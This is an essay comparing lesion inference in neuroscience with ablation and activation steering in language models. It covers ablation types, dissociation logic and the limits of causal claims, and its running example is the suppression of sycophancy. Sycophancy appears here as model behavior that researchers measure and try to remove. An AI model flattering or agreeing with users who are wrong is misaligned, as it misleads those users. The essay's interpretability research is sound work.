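# What lesion-inference methods from neuroscience teach about activation steering

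## Lesions in brains and interventions in language models

Researchers using the lesion method infer what a part of the brain does from what a person or an animal can no longer do after damage to it. Neurologists have relied on this method since the nineteenth century, and much of what they know about language, memory and movement began with it. Similarly, researchers who study large language models now delete or alter part of a model's internal activity while it runs and observe how the text it produces changes. Some do this to learn how the model works, and others to change its behavior, for example to make it less sycophantic (less ready to agree with a user who is wrong).

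Researchers who study brain lesions and those who intervene on language models both infer what a part does from the behavior that disappears when it is altered. This inference is less safe than it looks, because a behavior can disappear for several reasons. The system may no longer be able to produce it. The computation behind it may still run with its expression blocked, or another pathway may have taken over in a form that the test misses. The system may also be so impaired that it does very little well. Neuropsychologists have argued over these possibilities for more than a century. Applying their arguments to language models requires some knowledge of both kinds of system and of the tools for damaging them.

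### The lesion method

Researchers use lesions, meaning damage to or removal of part of a brain or network, to infer what that part does. In 1861 the French physician Paul Broca examined the brain of a man who for years had said little besides the syllable "tan", though he seemed to understand others. Broca found damage in the left frontal lobe and argued that producing speech depends on it. The reasoning was not new. Bell and Bultitude (2018) point out in *Methods matter* that Franz Josef Gall, the founder of phrenology, had placed a "word memory" area close to the same spot many years earlier, and that Jean Pierre Flourens was already removing tissue from animals' brains in the 1820s.

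Most human lesions come from strokes and injuries, so researchers cannot choose where they occur. Stroke damage follows the blood supply. Strokes involve the middle cerebral artery more often than the posterior cerebral artery, so some regions are rarely damaged, and the edge of a lesion almost never matches the border of a functional area. Surgical lesions are better documented, but they are made in brains that were already ill. A patient who has had tissue removed to treat epilepsy, for example, may also have lasting effects from years of seizures.

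In animals, the experimenter chooses the lesion site. Suction removes cortex under direct view but tends to remove passing nerve fibers too. Injecting a toxin such as ibotenic acid kills nerve cells and can spare those fibers. Both lesions are permanent. Lesions can also be made reversible by using a drug such as muscimol to quiet a small region for a few hours, or a loop of cold fluid against the cortex to do the same for a larger one. In optogenetics, a virus makes chosen cells produce a light-sensitive protein so that light can control them with millisecond precision. In people, magnetic pulses through the skull (transcranial magnetic stimulation, or TMS) disturb the cortex underneath for milliseconds to minutes.

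A permanent lesion gives the brain time to reorganize, and researchers typically see patients days, weeks or years after the damage. A reversible lesion, such as one made with TMS, lets them observe the immediate effect, which can be different. Bell and Bultitude cite work on the frontal eye fields, an area that helps to control gaze, in which patients with permanent damage were worse at suppressing eye movements, while TMS over the same area made people better at it. Interventions on a running language model are like reversible lesions because they last only as long as the run and leave the model unchanged afterwards.

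### How a transformer produces a token

Nearly all current language models are based on a design called the transformer. A transformer takes text split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs, for each token in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the steps in this computation, following the account in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021).

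The model first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. It has hundreds of them in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to it:

h(new) = h(old) + attention output + MLP output

The residual stream is a running vector, one at each token position, that the model's components add to. It does no processing itself. Whatever a component adds remains available to every later layer unless a later component cancels it by adding the opposite.

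The attention output is the sum of the outputs of several attention heads. Each head assigns a weight to the current position and every earlier one, takes the weighted sum of the linearly transformed vectors at those positions, and adds the result to the stream at the current position. This is how information moves from one word to another. The MLP, or feed-forward block, works on each position separately. Each of its many neurons computes a single number from the stream and multiplies its own fixed output vector by that number. The MLP output is the sum of these scaled vectors.

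Most models normalize the input to each block to give it a standard size. The older method, LayerNorm, subtracts the mean of the vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation. Many newer models only divide by the root mean square of the entries. After the last layer, the model normalizes the vector again and multiplies it by a matrix to get one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities.

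Since the final vector is a sum, each logit is a sum too, and we can measure how much of it came from a given head or neuron. That share is the component's direct effect, which is what its output contributes to the prediction without passing through later components. Normalization complicates this slightly. If we delete one large term, the total shrinks and the normalization step scales the remainder back up, which changes every other component's contribution a little.

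Ablations are harder to specify and interpret in some of the newest models. According to Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery*, a catalog of open models, GLM-5.4 of November 2026 runs its layers 27 to 54 twice for each token, so a researcher who ablates one of them must specify which pass. Tencent's Hy4 has four residual streams, and in most of its layers the MLP is a set of 256 "experts", of which 8 act on any given token, plus one that is always on. Ablating an expert that was idle on a given token does nothing to that token. Most intervention experiments use smaller models with simpler architectures.

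### Adding, subtracting and projecting

Activation steering means changing a model's internal activations while it runs, without changing its weights, to alter its behavior. The simplest form adds a vector to the residual stream:

h′ = h + αv

Here v is a direction that represents some behavior and α sets the strength. Researchers usually find v by averaging activations over prompts that bring out the behavior and over prompts that do not, then taking the difference between the two averages (*High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models*, 2026). Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues (2026), in *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation*, applied this method to the outputs of attention heads. For sycophancy, they paired a request to critique a haiku the user claims to love with the same request from a user who claims to hate it.

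To suppress a behavior one can subtract, which is the same formula with a negative α. Or one can delete from h whatever part of it lies along v. This is directional ablation, and for a v of length 1 the formula is

h′ = h − (v·h)v

where v·h, the dot product, measures how far h extends along v. *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (2025) sets the two methods side by side and applies both at every layer. For the deletion that is a sensible precaution, since a later layer could otherwise write the direction back in.

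A two-dimensional example with three prompts shows how they differ. Let v = (1, 0), and suppose the first coordinate tracks readiness to agree with the user and the second tracks something unrelated.

| Starting activation | After subtracting 2v | After directional ablation |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 2) | (1, 2) | (0, 2) |
| (1, 2) | (−1, 2) | (0, 2) |
| (−1, 2) | (−3, 2) | (0, 2) |

Subtraction shifts the first coordinate by the same amount on every prompt. On the first prompt it leaves some agreement behind, and on the second it pushes the coordinate below zero, which in a model might mean contradicting a user who is right. Directional ablation sets the coordinate to zero on every prompt, and applying it a second time changes nothing. It also raises the third prompt's coordinate from −1 to 0, which makes that response more agreeable even though the method is meant to remove agreement. Zero is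 also not necessarily neutral. If the first coordinate is usually around 4, the later layers have hardly ever received a value of 0, so some researchers would set it to its average instead.

Real models do not respond to steering as smoothly as the table suggests. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *PCA-guided Activation Scaling for Monotonic Bidirectional Control over LLM Sycophancy*, varied the strength of a sycophancy vector added to Gemma-2-9B, a small model from Google. At strength 120, the model answered one set of questions honestly 74.1 percent of the time. At strength 180, only 0.9 percent of its answers were honest and 45.0 percent were sycophantic. The other 54 percent were neither, which looks more like a general breakdown in the model's answers than a shift to sycophancy.

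Steering strengths are also hard to compare across models. In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) found that unscaled steering vectors were 12 to 27 percent of the length of the residual stream, depending on the size of the Qwen3 model, so the same α gave different relative strengths. When they expressed strength as a fraction of the residual stream's length, the effect on the target concept peaked at low to intermediate strength, then fell as the output degraded.

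Clamping fixes a quantity at a chosen value. Its usual object is a feature of a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions out of a very large learned set. If feature i has direction d and strength f(h) on the current input, clamping it to c gives

h′ = h + (c − f(h))d

A high c forces the feature on, and c = 0 turns it off. Turning off a feature that was already inactive does not change h, whereas directional ablation would still remove whatever other features had contributed along d. Single neurons can be clamped in the same way, but this is less effective. When Wu and colleagues clamped the neurons most selective for a concept, the text got worse and the concept did not appear. Adding a direction for Paris, spread across the whole residual stream, shifted a neutral story toward the Eiffel Tower, and the text stayed fluent.

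### What to put in place of a missing part

Ablation in the wider sense replaces the output of a whole component, such as a head or an MLP layer. As *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) observes, a transformer has no null value for such an output, so something has to go in its place. Write a(x) for the component's output on input x. Three replacements are common:

- zero ablation puts 0 in place of a(x);
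- mean ablation puts in the average of a(x′) over many inputs x′;
- resample ablation puts in a(x′) for one other input x′, drawn at random.

An attention head's output is the sum of a constant part, its average, and a part that varies with the input. As *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) explains, zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only the varying part. If later layers depend on the constant part much like a fixed offset, zeroing the head disrupts them even when the head carried no information about the current text.

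*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) calls the two kinds of harm deletion and spoofing. Deletion is the loss of information about the input. Spoofing is the insertion of false or inconsistent information, as when a resampled output carries the names from another sentence. To separate the two, Li and Janson searched for the constant replacement that hurts the model least and compared the damage with that from the usual methods. They tested the small model GPT-2 on completing sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to" with the right name. For the median component, the damage under the best constant was 11.1 percent of the damage under zero ablation, 17.7 percent of that under resampling and 33.0 percent of that under mean ablation. By this measure, most of the damage a researcher would have attributed to the component's absence came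 from the replacement value. The best constant is fitted to the task, so it may also compensate slightly for the missing component, and the damage measured with it is best taken as a lower bound on what the component contributes.

The choice of ablation method matters more in some experiments than in others. *Through the Looking Glass* reports necessity scores of 74 to 81 percent across the three methods when the components that matter to a prediction are replaced. When those components are instead kept and everything else is replaced, the prediction survives in 33 percent of cases under zero ablation, 5 percent under mean ablation and 3 percent under resampling.

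### Lesion and stimulation

Psychologists were damaging artificial networks long before large language models existed. In 1991 Geoffrey Hinton and Tim Shallice lesioned small networks, which then made reading errors like those of people with deep dyslexia (described in *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, 2026). The tools now used on language models correspond roughly to those of neuroscience as follows.

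| Intervention on a model | Nearest counterpart in a brain |
|---|---|
| Zero ablation | Excision, or complete silencing by cold or a drug |
| Mean ablation | None in common use; it would hold a region at its average output |
| Resample ablation | None; it would play back the region's activity from another occasion |
| Directional ablation | None close; it would erase one pattern of activity and leave the cells firing |
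| Adding a vector | Electrical or optogenetic stimulation |
| Subtracting a vector | Inhibition, except that a cell cannot fire less than not at all |
| Clamping a feature | Optogenetic control of a chosen group of cells, on or off |

Ablation resembles a lesion, and adding a vector resembles stimulation. A lesion tests whether a part is necessary for a behavior, while stimulation tests whether activity there is enough to produce it. Bell and Bultitude give the example of rapid eye movements. Applying a current to either the frontal eye fields or the superior colliculus, a structure in the midbrain, triggers one. Either site can therefore drive the eyes, but this doesn't show which one does so when an animal looks around on its own.

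In language models too, an attention head whose removal changes the response is sometimes a poor target for steering, depending on how the steering is done. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues chose heads to steer in several ways, including zeroing each head to see how far the response shifted and replacing its output with the value from a contrasting prompt. They then tried to reduce sycophancy in the model Qwen-14B by overwriting the outputs of the chosen heads with an average. Averaged over many settings, this worked 77 percent of the time with heads found by replacement, 59 percent with heads picked at random, and only 24 percent with heads found by zeroing. When they added a difference vector instead of overwriting, replacement and zeroing did about equally well (78 and 79 percent, against 64 for random heads).

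### Where the comparison breaks down

Brains adapt after a lesion, often within days. *The Neuroscience Lens*, an online guide to judging experiments of this sort, wrongly describes a lesioned brain as a system that cannot adapt. A language model, by contrast, relearns nothing during the experiment because its weights stay fixed, although later components can make up for part of a loss within a single run.

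Interventions on a model are also exact and repeatable. Setting head 7 of layer 12 to zero changes that head's output without changing any other component's weights, whereas a surgeon can damage a neighboring fiber tract and a drug can spread further than intended. Chris Olah's essay *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021) adds that researchers can record every neuron on as many inputs as they like, return later to the same unchanged neurons, and share the identical network with another laboratory, which neuroscientists cannot do with a brain.

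Perhaps the largest advantage is that the intact model remains available. Few stroke patients took the relevant test before their stroke, so neuropsychologists usually compare them with other people. A model can run on the same prompt with and without the intervention, and any difference in the next-token probabilities is due to the intervention. The comparison is this direct for only one token, because the two runs no longer have the same input once the altered model has written a different word.

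However, deleting a neuron or direction exactly may still remove parts of several unrelated features. Networks can represent many more features than they have neurons by letting the features overlap, which causes some interference, as *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains. Researchers also don't fully understand these networks despite having full access to them. *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (2022) warns that one can know every low-level detail of a network and still lack a satisfying explanation of how it works.

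Training does not prepare a language model for ablation, and the later layers of an ablated model may receive inputs they never received during training. *Artificial Aphasias* therefore treats the pattern of failures after a lesion as a controlled stress test of the model, not as a description of what the missing component normally does.

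## What a deficit after a single lesion shows

The simplest argument from a lesion has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The lesion hit part A.
2. Behavior X then failed.
3. The damaged system is the normal system minus A.
4. So A performs X.

Broca's argument about speech has this form, and so does the claim that a language model has a "sycophancy direction" because it stops flattering users when a researcher deletes that direction. The conclusion doesn't follow even if all three premises are true, since A may only do something that X depends on. The third premise is also usually false in the sense required for the argument.

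The first premise causes little trouble in language models, where interventions are exact, though researchers still have to decide which variables make up one part. The second premise depends on the test. The probability a model assigns to the right answer can fall a long way before the model gives a wrong one, so X may count as having "failed" if the researcher records the probability but not if they record the answer.

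### What has to be true of the damaged system

A neurologist can use lesions to predict symptoms without any theory of the mind. Cognitive neuropsychologists want to work out from patients how the normal mind is organized, and for that they need assumptions about how a damaged mind relates to an intact one. They argued over these in the 1980s and 1990s, and four of them acquired names:

- Modularity: the mind consists of separable components, each with its own job.
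- Universality: all normal people have the same components, connected in the same way.
- Subtractivity: damage takes components or connections away and adds nothing new. Alfonso Caramazza's condition of "transparency" is close to this.
- Locality: the undamaged components go on working as they did before.

In *On the Methods of Cognitive Neuropsychology*, the philosopher Clark Glymour (1994) used assumptions of this kind to ask what evidence from patients could settle in principle. He drew the mind as a diagram of modules and one-way connections. He assumed that all normal people share one diagram, and that a patient's diagram is the normal one with some modules or connections deleted. A capacity fails if any path it needs is missing. Glymour knew that real minds have feedback and alternative routes, but he left them out because a question that no method can settle without them will not get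 easier when they are added.

Universality is doubtful even for networks that share a design and a training task. In *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, Philip Quirke (2026) trained three tiny transformers to add and subtract, starting each from different random weights. All three learned to answer perfectly, but only one came to hold the requested operation in a compact form at a single position in the residual stream, where an intervention could swap it for the other operation. A researcher who generalized from that network would have been wrong about the other two. Universality is unnecessary for anyone who steers one model and draws conclusions only about that model, but it is harder for neuropsychologists to do without, because they usually have to compare patients with other people.

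Subtractivity fails in patients who find a new way to do an old task. Some people who can no longer recognize written words at a glance learn to spell them out letter by letter, so the psychologist is partly observing a method that skilled readers hardly use. A language model with fixed weights can't learn a new method this way, so apart from the replacement value, the ablated model is the old one minus the missing part. Locality can fail even in a system where nothing has been added or relearned.

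In *Gadgets and understanding the brain*, a reminiscence recorded in 2006, the perceptual psychologist Richard Gregory used a radio to explain why he objected to deducing what a part does from what happens without it. Removing a part may make the radio howl, but it would be silly to conclude that the part was a howl suppressor. The remaining parts form a different system, and they work differently because their surroundings have changed. Gregory had first made this argument decades earlier, at Britain's National Physical Laboratory, against neurologists who assumed that missing tissue must have been holding the new symptom back. The argument applies equally to losses. If the radio goes silent, the missing part need not have been the source of the sound. Gregory did accept localization in very broad terms, with vision in one place and memory in another.

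In *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022) removed every neuron and every connection, one at a time, from a very small network they had evolved to play the arcade game Space Invaders. They left all the other weights unchanged. The network received 12 numbers describing the screen, chose among six actions, and scored 337 points on average, against 148 for random play. Removing one neuron's connection to itself did the most damage. Yet removing that whole neuron, with all eleven of its connections including the one to itself, did almost no harm.

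Glymour's assumptions rule this out, because under them removing more can never reduce the deficit. His diagrams also contain no loops. The neuron without its loop probably kept sending signals, but the wrong ones, which disrupted the rest of the network more than silence did. A researcher would have judged the neuron unimportant or the loop vital, depending on which of the two they tested alone.

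Farah (1994) argued in *Neuropsychological inference with an interactive brain* that, for brains, locality is probably false in general. She traced the assumption to the idea that each module works only on its own inputs and can't draw on what the rest of the mind contains. If components constantly exchange partial results, damage to one changes what the others do. In one of her examples, patients lose much of their knowledge of living things but keep most of their knowledge of man-made objects. If we assume locality, this points to a separate store for knowledge of living things. But if components interact, the damage may be to visual knowledge, which people rely on more to tell animals apart than to tell tools apart. The patients' knowledge of animals' habits would then suffer too, because it has lost the support of visual knowledge. She made similar arguments about face recognition and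 about shifting attention away from an object.

Her critics objected less to giving up the locality assumption than to the rest of her argument. *Local representations without the locality assumption* (1994) replied that many neuropsychologists had already stopped relying on the assumption, and that dropping it doesn't require accepting that the mind spreads each piece of knowledge over many units. Crusio (1997), in *Neuropsychological inference using a microphrenological approach does not need a locality assumption*, found her case convincing but saw no new research strategy in it. He proposed comparing natural differences in people's brain anatomy with differences in their behavior, which requires no lesion.

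A transformer's architecture nearly guarantees that locality fails, because after a head is removed, every later layer receives a residual stream without that head's contribution. How much this matters varies by component, so researchers have to measure it for each one.

### Necessary parts that do none of the work

A computer needs its power supply to add up a column of figures in a spreadsheet, but the power supply doesn't do the addition. "The system needs A for X" can therefore mean at least three things, and a deficit is stronger evidence for some of them than for others.

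Part A is necessary for X if X fails without it, on this input and with the rest of the system as it is. A contributes to X if performance is better with A than without it, even if only slightly. A computes X if it carries out the step that turns the relevant input into the relevant output, as an adding circuit turns two numbers into their sum. A complete failure after a lesion is evidence that the part was necessary under those conditions, and a partial failure is evidence that it contributed, but neither shows what the part computes.

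When a computer's power supply dies, everything stops at once, so the fault is easy to recognize. A failing power supply is harder to spot because the computer may still run a text editor but cut out during a video game, which makes the power supply look like a part that specializes in games.

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tried the lesion method on the MOS 6502, a processor that engineers understand completely. It was used in the Apple I, and a nearly identical chip ran Atari's home video game system. Enthusiasts had photographed the 6502 under a microscope and built a simulation accurate down to each of its 3,510 transistors. Jonas and Kording used the simulation to run Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall as three "behaviors". They removed one transistor at a time and checked whether the processor could still start each game.

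Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. At most 385 others stopped one or two games when removed. By the argument at the start of this section, those that stopped only one would be Donkey Kong transistors or Space Invaders transistors.

Jonas and Kording called this finding "grossly misleading". A transistor helps to implement a simple function, such as adding two binary digits, that isn't specific to any game. If one game fails without the transistor and another doesn't, that is only indirect evidence of its role, and the pattern would probably not hold for a fourth game. The chip does have modules, including registers that store numbers and a unit that does arithmetic, so the assumption of modularity was correct. The inference still failed because no game corresponds to a module, and sorting transistors by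 game therefore can't reveal the modules.

One could object that the test was unfair, since no neuropsychologist would treat playing Donkey Kong as a single function. Jonas and Kording partly agree, writing that the lesions could have been more informative if they had been able to make the processor repeat one arithmetic operation. But they reply that neuroscientists have the same problem, because it is extremely hard to find a behavior that uses only one process in the brain. The chip also has much less redundancy than a brain, so the large share of transistors whose loss was fatal doesn't indicate what happens when neurons die. The experiment is strongest as evidence against combining very small lesions with very broad tests. Jonas and Kording also think that even learning which large circuit handles which function is only a first step toward understanding.

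Sycophancy is a broad behavior too. To flatter a user who is wrong, a model may have to represent what the user believes, estimate whether it is true, and select a tone. If deleting a direction stops the flattery, that direction could be involved in any of these steps, or in something more general, such as deferring to the user.

### Four kinds of evidence about one attention head

Interpretability researchers often assign a role to an attention head based on several tests. Quirke asked whether those tests agree. A head is necessary if zeroing it damages the behavior. Task information is decodable from the head if a simple classifier can identify the kind of problem from its output. A head passes same-prompt repair if restoring its original output on the same prompt undoes the damage. Cross-prompt transfer is a stricter test, in which the researcher copies the head's output from an addition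 prompt into a subtraction prompt and checks whether the model now adds. A head that only helped the model read its own prompt could pass the first three tests but would fail this one.

The models were the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. The problems came in five families (arithmetic, comparing numbers, properties of numbers such as odd or even, dates, and clock times), with factual questions as a control. Quirke scored each head by how much zeroing it hurt performance on one family, minus the most it hurt any other, and took the top five heads for each model and family. Zeroing the five heads together did clearly selective damage in 13 of the 18 combinations of model and family, counting factual questions as a family, but not in the other five. For example, zeroing Mistral's five "arithmetic" heads reduced performance by 0.951 on arithmetic and 0.953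 on another family.

For clock-time problems in Qwen, zeroing the top five heads lowered the natural logarithm of the right answer's probability by 1.875 nats, which cut the probability to about 15 percent of its original value. The drop was at most 0.486 nats for every other problem family. A classifier could also identify the problem family from Qwen's selected heads, with 77 to 91 percent accuracy depending on the family.

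The leading head of the five, in the model's first layer, looked especially promising. Restoring its output at the prompt tokens repaired 82 percent of the damage from losing it, while restoring it at the answer tokens repaired 6 percent. For all five heads together, the figures were 72 and 48 percent. The model therefore needs this head while it processes the problem, which is when one would expect it to detect whether to add or subtract.

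Quirke then copied the head's output from prompts asking for time addition into matched prompts asking for time subtraction. The log-probability of the source prompt's answer rose by 1.209, more than tripling its probability. But the score rose by 1.338 when both prompts asked for the same computation, so there was no new operation to transfer. Other candidate answers also gained, including distractors that only had the right format. The head had carried over something general about the source prompt, so the first increase doesn't show that it transferred "add".

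Quirke lists eight heads or sets of heads, including this one, for which restoring the prompt positions repaired most of the damage. All eight failed the transfer test. One Llama head for number properties had a repair score of 1.00, meaning complete repair, but a transfer score of 0.001. A comparison head in the same model moved the score by 0.21 in the wrong direction. The closest to a success was a group of directions within one Qwen head that responded to ordering problems, such as finding the largest or smallest item. Pushing along them raised the source answer's log-probability by 0.222, but the model's top answer never changed on the close calls, where a small push should have been enough.

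Some of the weaker tests were easy to pass. Heads picked at random from the same layers separated the problem families at least as well as the selected heads, so decodability barely distinguishes one head from another. Whether a head appeared necessary depended on the measure. One Qwen head stood out for arithmetic when Quirke looked at log-probabilities. But when the model wrote out its answers, zeroing that head spoiled 9.2 percent of them on arithmetic problems and 10.0 percent in the worst-hit control family. The head seems to support several kinds of answers, so its role looks more general than performing addition.

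A transfer could also fail because the method can't detect a transferable state. Quirke tested for this with two positive controls. One used a function vector, a direction averaged from prompts that demonstrate a task by example. Adding it to a Qwen prompt that left the task open raised the success rate from 26.7 to 80 percent, but it had no effect on a prompt that explicitly asked for the opposite task. The other used the tiny transformer that held its operation in one place. There the intervention raised the rate of switched answers from 4 to 94 percent, compared with 33 percent for the strongest control vector of the same length. Neither control covers the case that failed, which was an attention head in a full-sized model working against an explicit instruction. The failures therefore don't prove that these models have no portable "add" state.

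The full transfer test, with its matched controls, also covered only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and computation family, with 25 problems per family and no model above 8 billion parameters. It tested only attention heads, so MLP layers or directions in the residual stream might carry what the heads do not.

Quirke did try one residual-stream direction in Qwen, on composed problems of the form (a ± b) × c. A classifier could easily tell from the activations whether the inner operation was addition or subtraction. Pushing the activations along that direction produced the other operation's answer in 0 of 32 attempts each way, which makes a true rate above 11 percent unlikely. However, one of the two pushes hardly affected the model, so that half of the result is weak. An attempt to repeat the experiment in Llama failed before the intervention, so it neither supports nor contradicts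 the Qwen result.

These results show that a head can be necessary, readable and repairable without performing the computation a researcher might attribute to it from those three findings. They leave open whether a portable state exists elsewhere in the models.

### What one steering result supports

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, sort such claims using a three-rung ladder devised by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The lowest rung covers associations, for example that activity along a direction v tends to accompany sycophantic answers. The middle rung covers the effects of interventions, such as how the rate of sycophancy changes when someone alters that activity. The top rung covers counterfactuals about a single case, such as whether this answer to this user would have been different if the activity had been different.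 Evidence from one rung does not support claims on a higher one.

A steering experiment belongs on the middle rung. In Pearl's notation it shows that

p(y | do(h := h + αv)) changes with α

where y is the model's output and "do" means that the researcher sets the activation instead of waiting for it to occur. Joshi and colleagues conclude that v is a handle on the behavior. They do not think this shows that v is a variable the model itself uses to produce the behavior. The vector may mix several concepts, a different vector may work just as well, and the edit may act through a pathway that is idle in normal use.

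They also place necessity on the top rung, which makes it sound harder to test than it is. Running the model on one prompt with and without the component is enough to show how that ablation affects the output on that prompt, though not whether another component could have done the same job or whether the result holds on other prompts.

In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, Joshi and colleagues found that roughly half could be read as stronger than the evidence supports. That figure depends on how the annotators assigned verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates" to rungs of the causal ladder, and some researchers may not intend these words causally.

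Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, want papers to list the assumptions behind each causal claim, as economists do. For experiments that replace activations, they name three: the chosen components account for all the routes to the behavior, the edit does not activate a dormant route, and the measure captures the property of interest. They found no section devoted to such assumptions in any of 30 papers, but this is weak evidence because their coders worked from titles, abstracts and publication details, where one would not expect to find such a section. A single coder's closer reading of ten papers is more useful. None had such a section, though six discussed the assumptions in part.

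Suppose a researcher subtracts a vector at one layer and the share of sycophantic answers on a set of test prompts falls from 60 to 15 percent. The researcher can say that this edit, at this layer and strength, lowers measured sycophancy on prompts of this kind. If deleting the direction has the same effect, the researcher can add that the model's sycophantic answers on those prompts depend on activity along that direction when everything else is left unchanged. To say that the direction represents sycophancy, the researcher would need to show that the edit works on quite different prompts, does not change unrelated behavior, and combines predictably with other interventions.

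Even the modest claim about this particular vector needs a matched random control. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues often reduced sycophancy by overwriting randomly chosen heads. If they had tested only one carefully selected set and succeeded just as often, they would have had no evidence that the selection mattered.

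## Double dissociation and what it rules out

A lesion that impairs one ability is more informative if it leaves another intact, since a general breakdown would have impaired both. This pattern, called a single dissociation, does not show that the two abilities rely on different parts of the system.

Suppose tasks X and Y draw on one shared resource, and the intact system has 80 units of it. X needs 60 units and Y needs 30. A lesion that cuts the supply to 40 units stops X and leaves Y intact, even though it damaged something both tasks use. Neuropsychologists call this a resource artifact. *Double dissociation and isolable cognitive processes* (Chater and Ganis, 1991) illustrates it with running and walking. Many people can walk normally but hardly run because running demands more of the same legs and lungs, so the difference is not evidence that running has its own organs.

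This explanation works in only one direction. Presumably nobody can run but not walk, and in the example with 80 units, no cut in the supply could stop Y while X continued. A second lesion that stopped Y but not X would be hard to explain this way.

### Teuber's definition and Shallice's three grades

The neuropsychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber introduced the term "double dissociation" in 1955 while discussing evidence that damage to the temporal lobes impairs the ability to tell things apart by sight but not by touch. *Double Dissociation* (Davies, 2010) recounts Teuber's worry that the temporal lobes might serve both senses and that vision might just be more vulnerable. A lesion elsewhere that impaired touch but spared vision would count against that explanation. Teuber even said that "conclusive proof" of a specific function needs such a pair of results. Lawrence Weiskrantz, another neuropsychologist,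 objected in 1968 that the conclusion does not follow logically, though he later called the argument pragmatic but no less valuable for that.

Teuber required the two lesions to be in different places because he wanted to know where in the brain each function is located. Cognitive neuropsychologists later dropped that condition because they study the components of the mind. For them, two patients with opposite deficits are enough, wherever the damage is.

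The best-known pair of patients had opposite memory problems. H.M., who had lost parts of both temporal lobes to surgery, could not form lasting memories of new events, yet he could repeat a string of six digits. K.F., who had a severe head injury, could recall only the first of two digits he heard, yet he learned pairs of words normally. Most psychologists of the 1960s believed that information reaches long-term memory through short-term memory. H.M. fitted that theory, but K.F. did not, because he could learn despite his poor short-term memory. When Elizabeth Warrington first suggested to her colleague Tim Shallice that K.F. had this pattern, he told her it was theoretically impossible.

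In his 1988 book *From Neuropsychology to Mental Structure*, Shallice graded dissociations by how clear they are. In a classical dissociation the patient performs one task within the normal range and the other below it. In a strong dissociation both scores are below normal, but one is far better than the other. In a trend dissociation one score is only somewhat better. A double dissociation can combine any of these.

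Researchers can easily misclassify a patient. If the normal range ends two standard deviations below the average, a patient who scores 1.9 below on X and 2.1 below on Y counts as normal on one task and impaired on the other, though the two scores barely differ. According to *Evaluation of criteria for classical dissociations in single case* (2005), researchers who use the conventional criteria will very often find a dissociation in a patient whose two deficits are equal. Even with better criteria, they can mistake one grade of dissociation for another. In most of the scenarios simulated in *Detecting dissociations in single case studies* (2006), a patient with a strong dissociation was more likely to be classified as a classical case. How the four scores compare with each other matters more than the grade.

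### What crossed scores exclude

Take two lesions, A and B, with these results:

| | Score on X | Score on Y |
|---|---|---|
| Lesion A | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Lesion B | 0.9 | 0.4 |

Suppose that scores on tasks X and Y depend only on r, the amount of some resource that remains after a lesion. The score on X is f(r) and the score on Y is g(r), and we assume that neither score falls as r rises. Lesions A and B leave amounts r(A) and r(B).

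1. X is better after lesion B, since f(r(B)) = 0.9 and f(r(A)) = 0.4. Because f never falls as r rises, r(B) must be greater than r(A).
2. Because g never falls either, g(r(B)) must be at least g(r(A)), which is 0.9.
3. But g(r(B)) is 0.4, which is a contradiction.

Therefore, no single quantity of this kind can produce both rows. The proof holds regardless of how hard the tasks are or how steeply performance drops, so it rules out any resource artifact.

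The proof compares the two lesions on the same task, down the columns of the table. Researchers often compare across the rows instead and note that each patient is better at a different task, which is not enough. *Quantifying Dissociations in Neuropsychological Research* (Bates, Appelbaum and colleagues, 2003) gives an example in which performance on one task falls in proportion to the capacity lost, while performance on another holds up until about 30 percent of capacity is gone and then collapses. A patient who has lost 25 percent might score 75 on the first task and 98 on the second, and a patient who has lost 70 percent might score 30 and 10. Each patient is better at a different task, but the second patient is worse at both, and the only difference between them is how much of a single capacity they have lost.

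Shallice had already described this problem, and Davies adds that even two classical dissociations may not avoid it. Each patient can be normal on one task and impaired on the other without the patients differing significantly from each other on both tasks. To avoid the problem, one patient must do significantly better than the other on the first task and significantly worse on the second.

The gap between a patient's scores on two tests also has to be larger than chance would produce. Bates and colleagues point out that how large this is depends on how closely the tests are related. Even a moderate gap is unusual if the two scores tend to rise and fall together across patients, whereas a large gap is ordinary if the tests are nearly unrelated. They compared several definitions of dissociation on two groups of patients in Rome, 204 with suspected language deficits and 146 with suspected neglect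 (a failure to notice things on one side). The pairs of tests had correlations from 0.21 to 0.84. Calculations that left out the correlation missed many unusual cases, especially with closely related tests. Unreliable tests cause the opposite error, because random error weakens the correlation and makes gaps between scores more common.

### Reversed association

The proof assumed that more of the quantity never lowers a score, which is not always true. For example, a language model that was more ready to agree with the user would do better on questions where the user is right and worse on questions where the user is wrong. If one lesion raised this readiness and another lowered it, the four scores would cross, even though both lesions had acted on the same quantity.

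Dunn and Kirsner (1988), in *Discovering Functionally Independent Mental Processes*, proposed a test that also covers this case. It looks for a reversed association, which they defined as any relation between two tasks that is not monotonic, meaning that as one score rises, the other neither only rises nor only falls. Kadlec and van Rooij (2003), in *Beyond Existence*, explain that this requires one pair of conditions between which both scores rise, and another pair, which may share a condition with the first, between which one score rises and the other falls.

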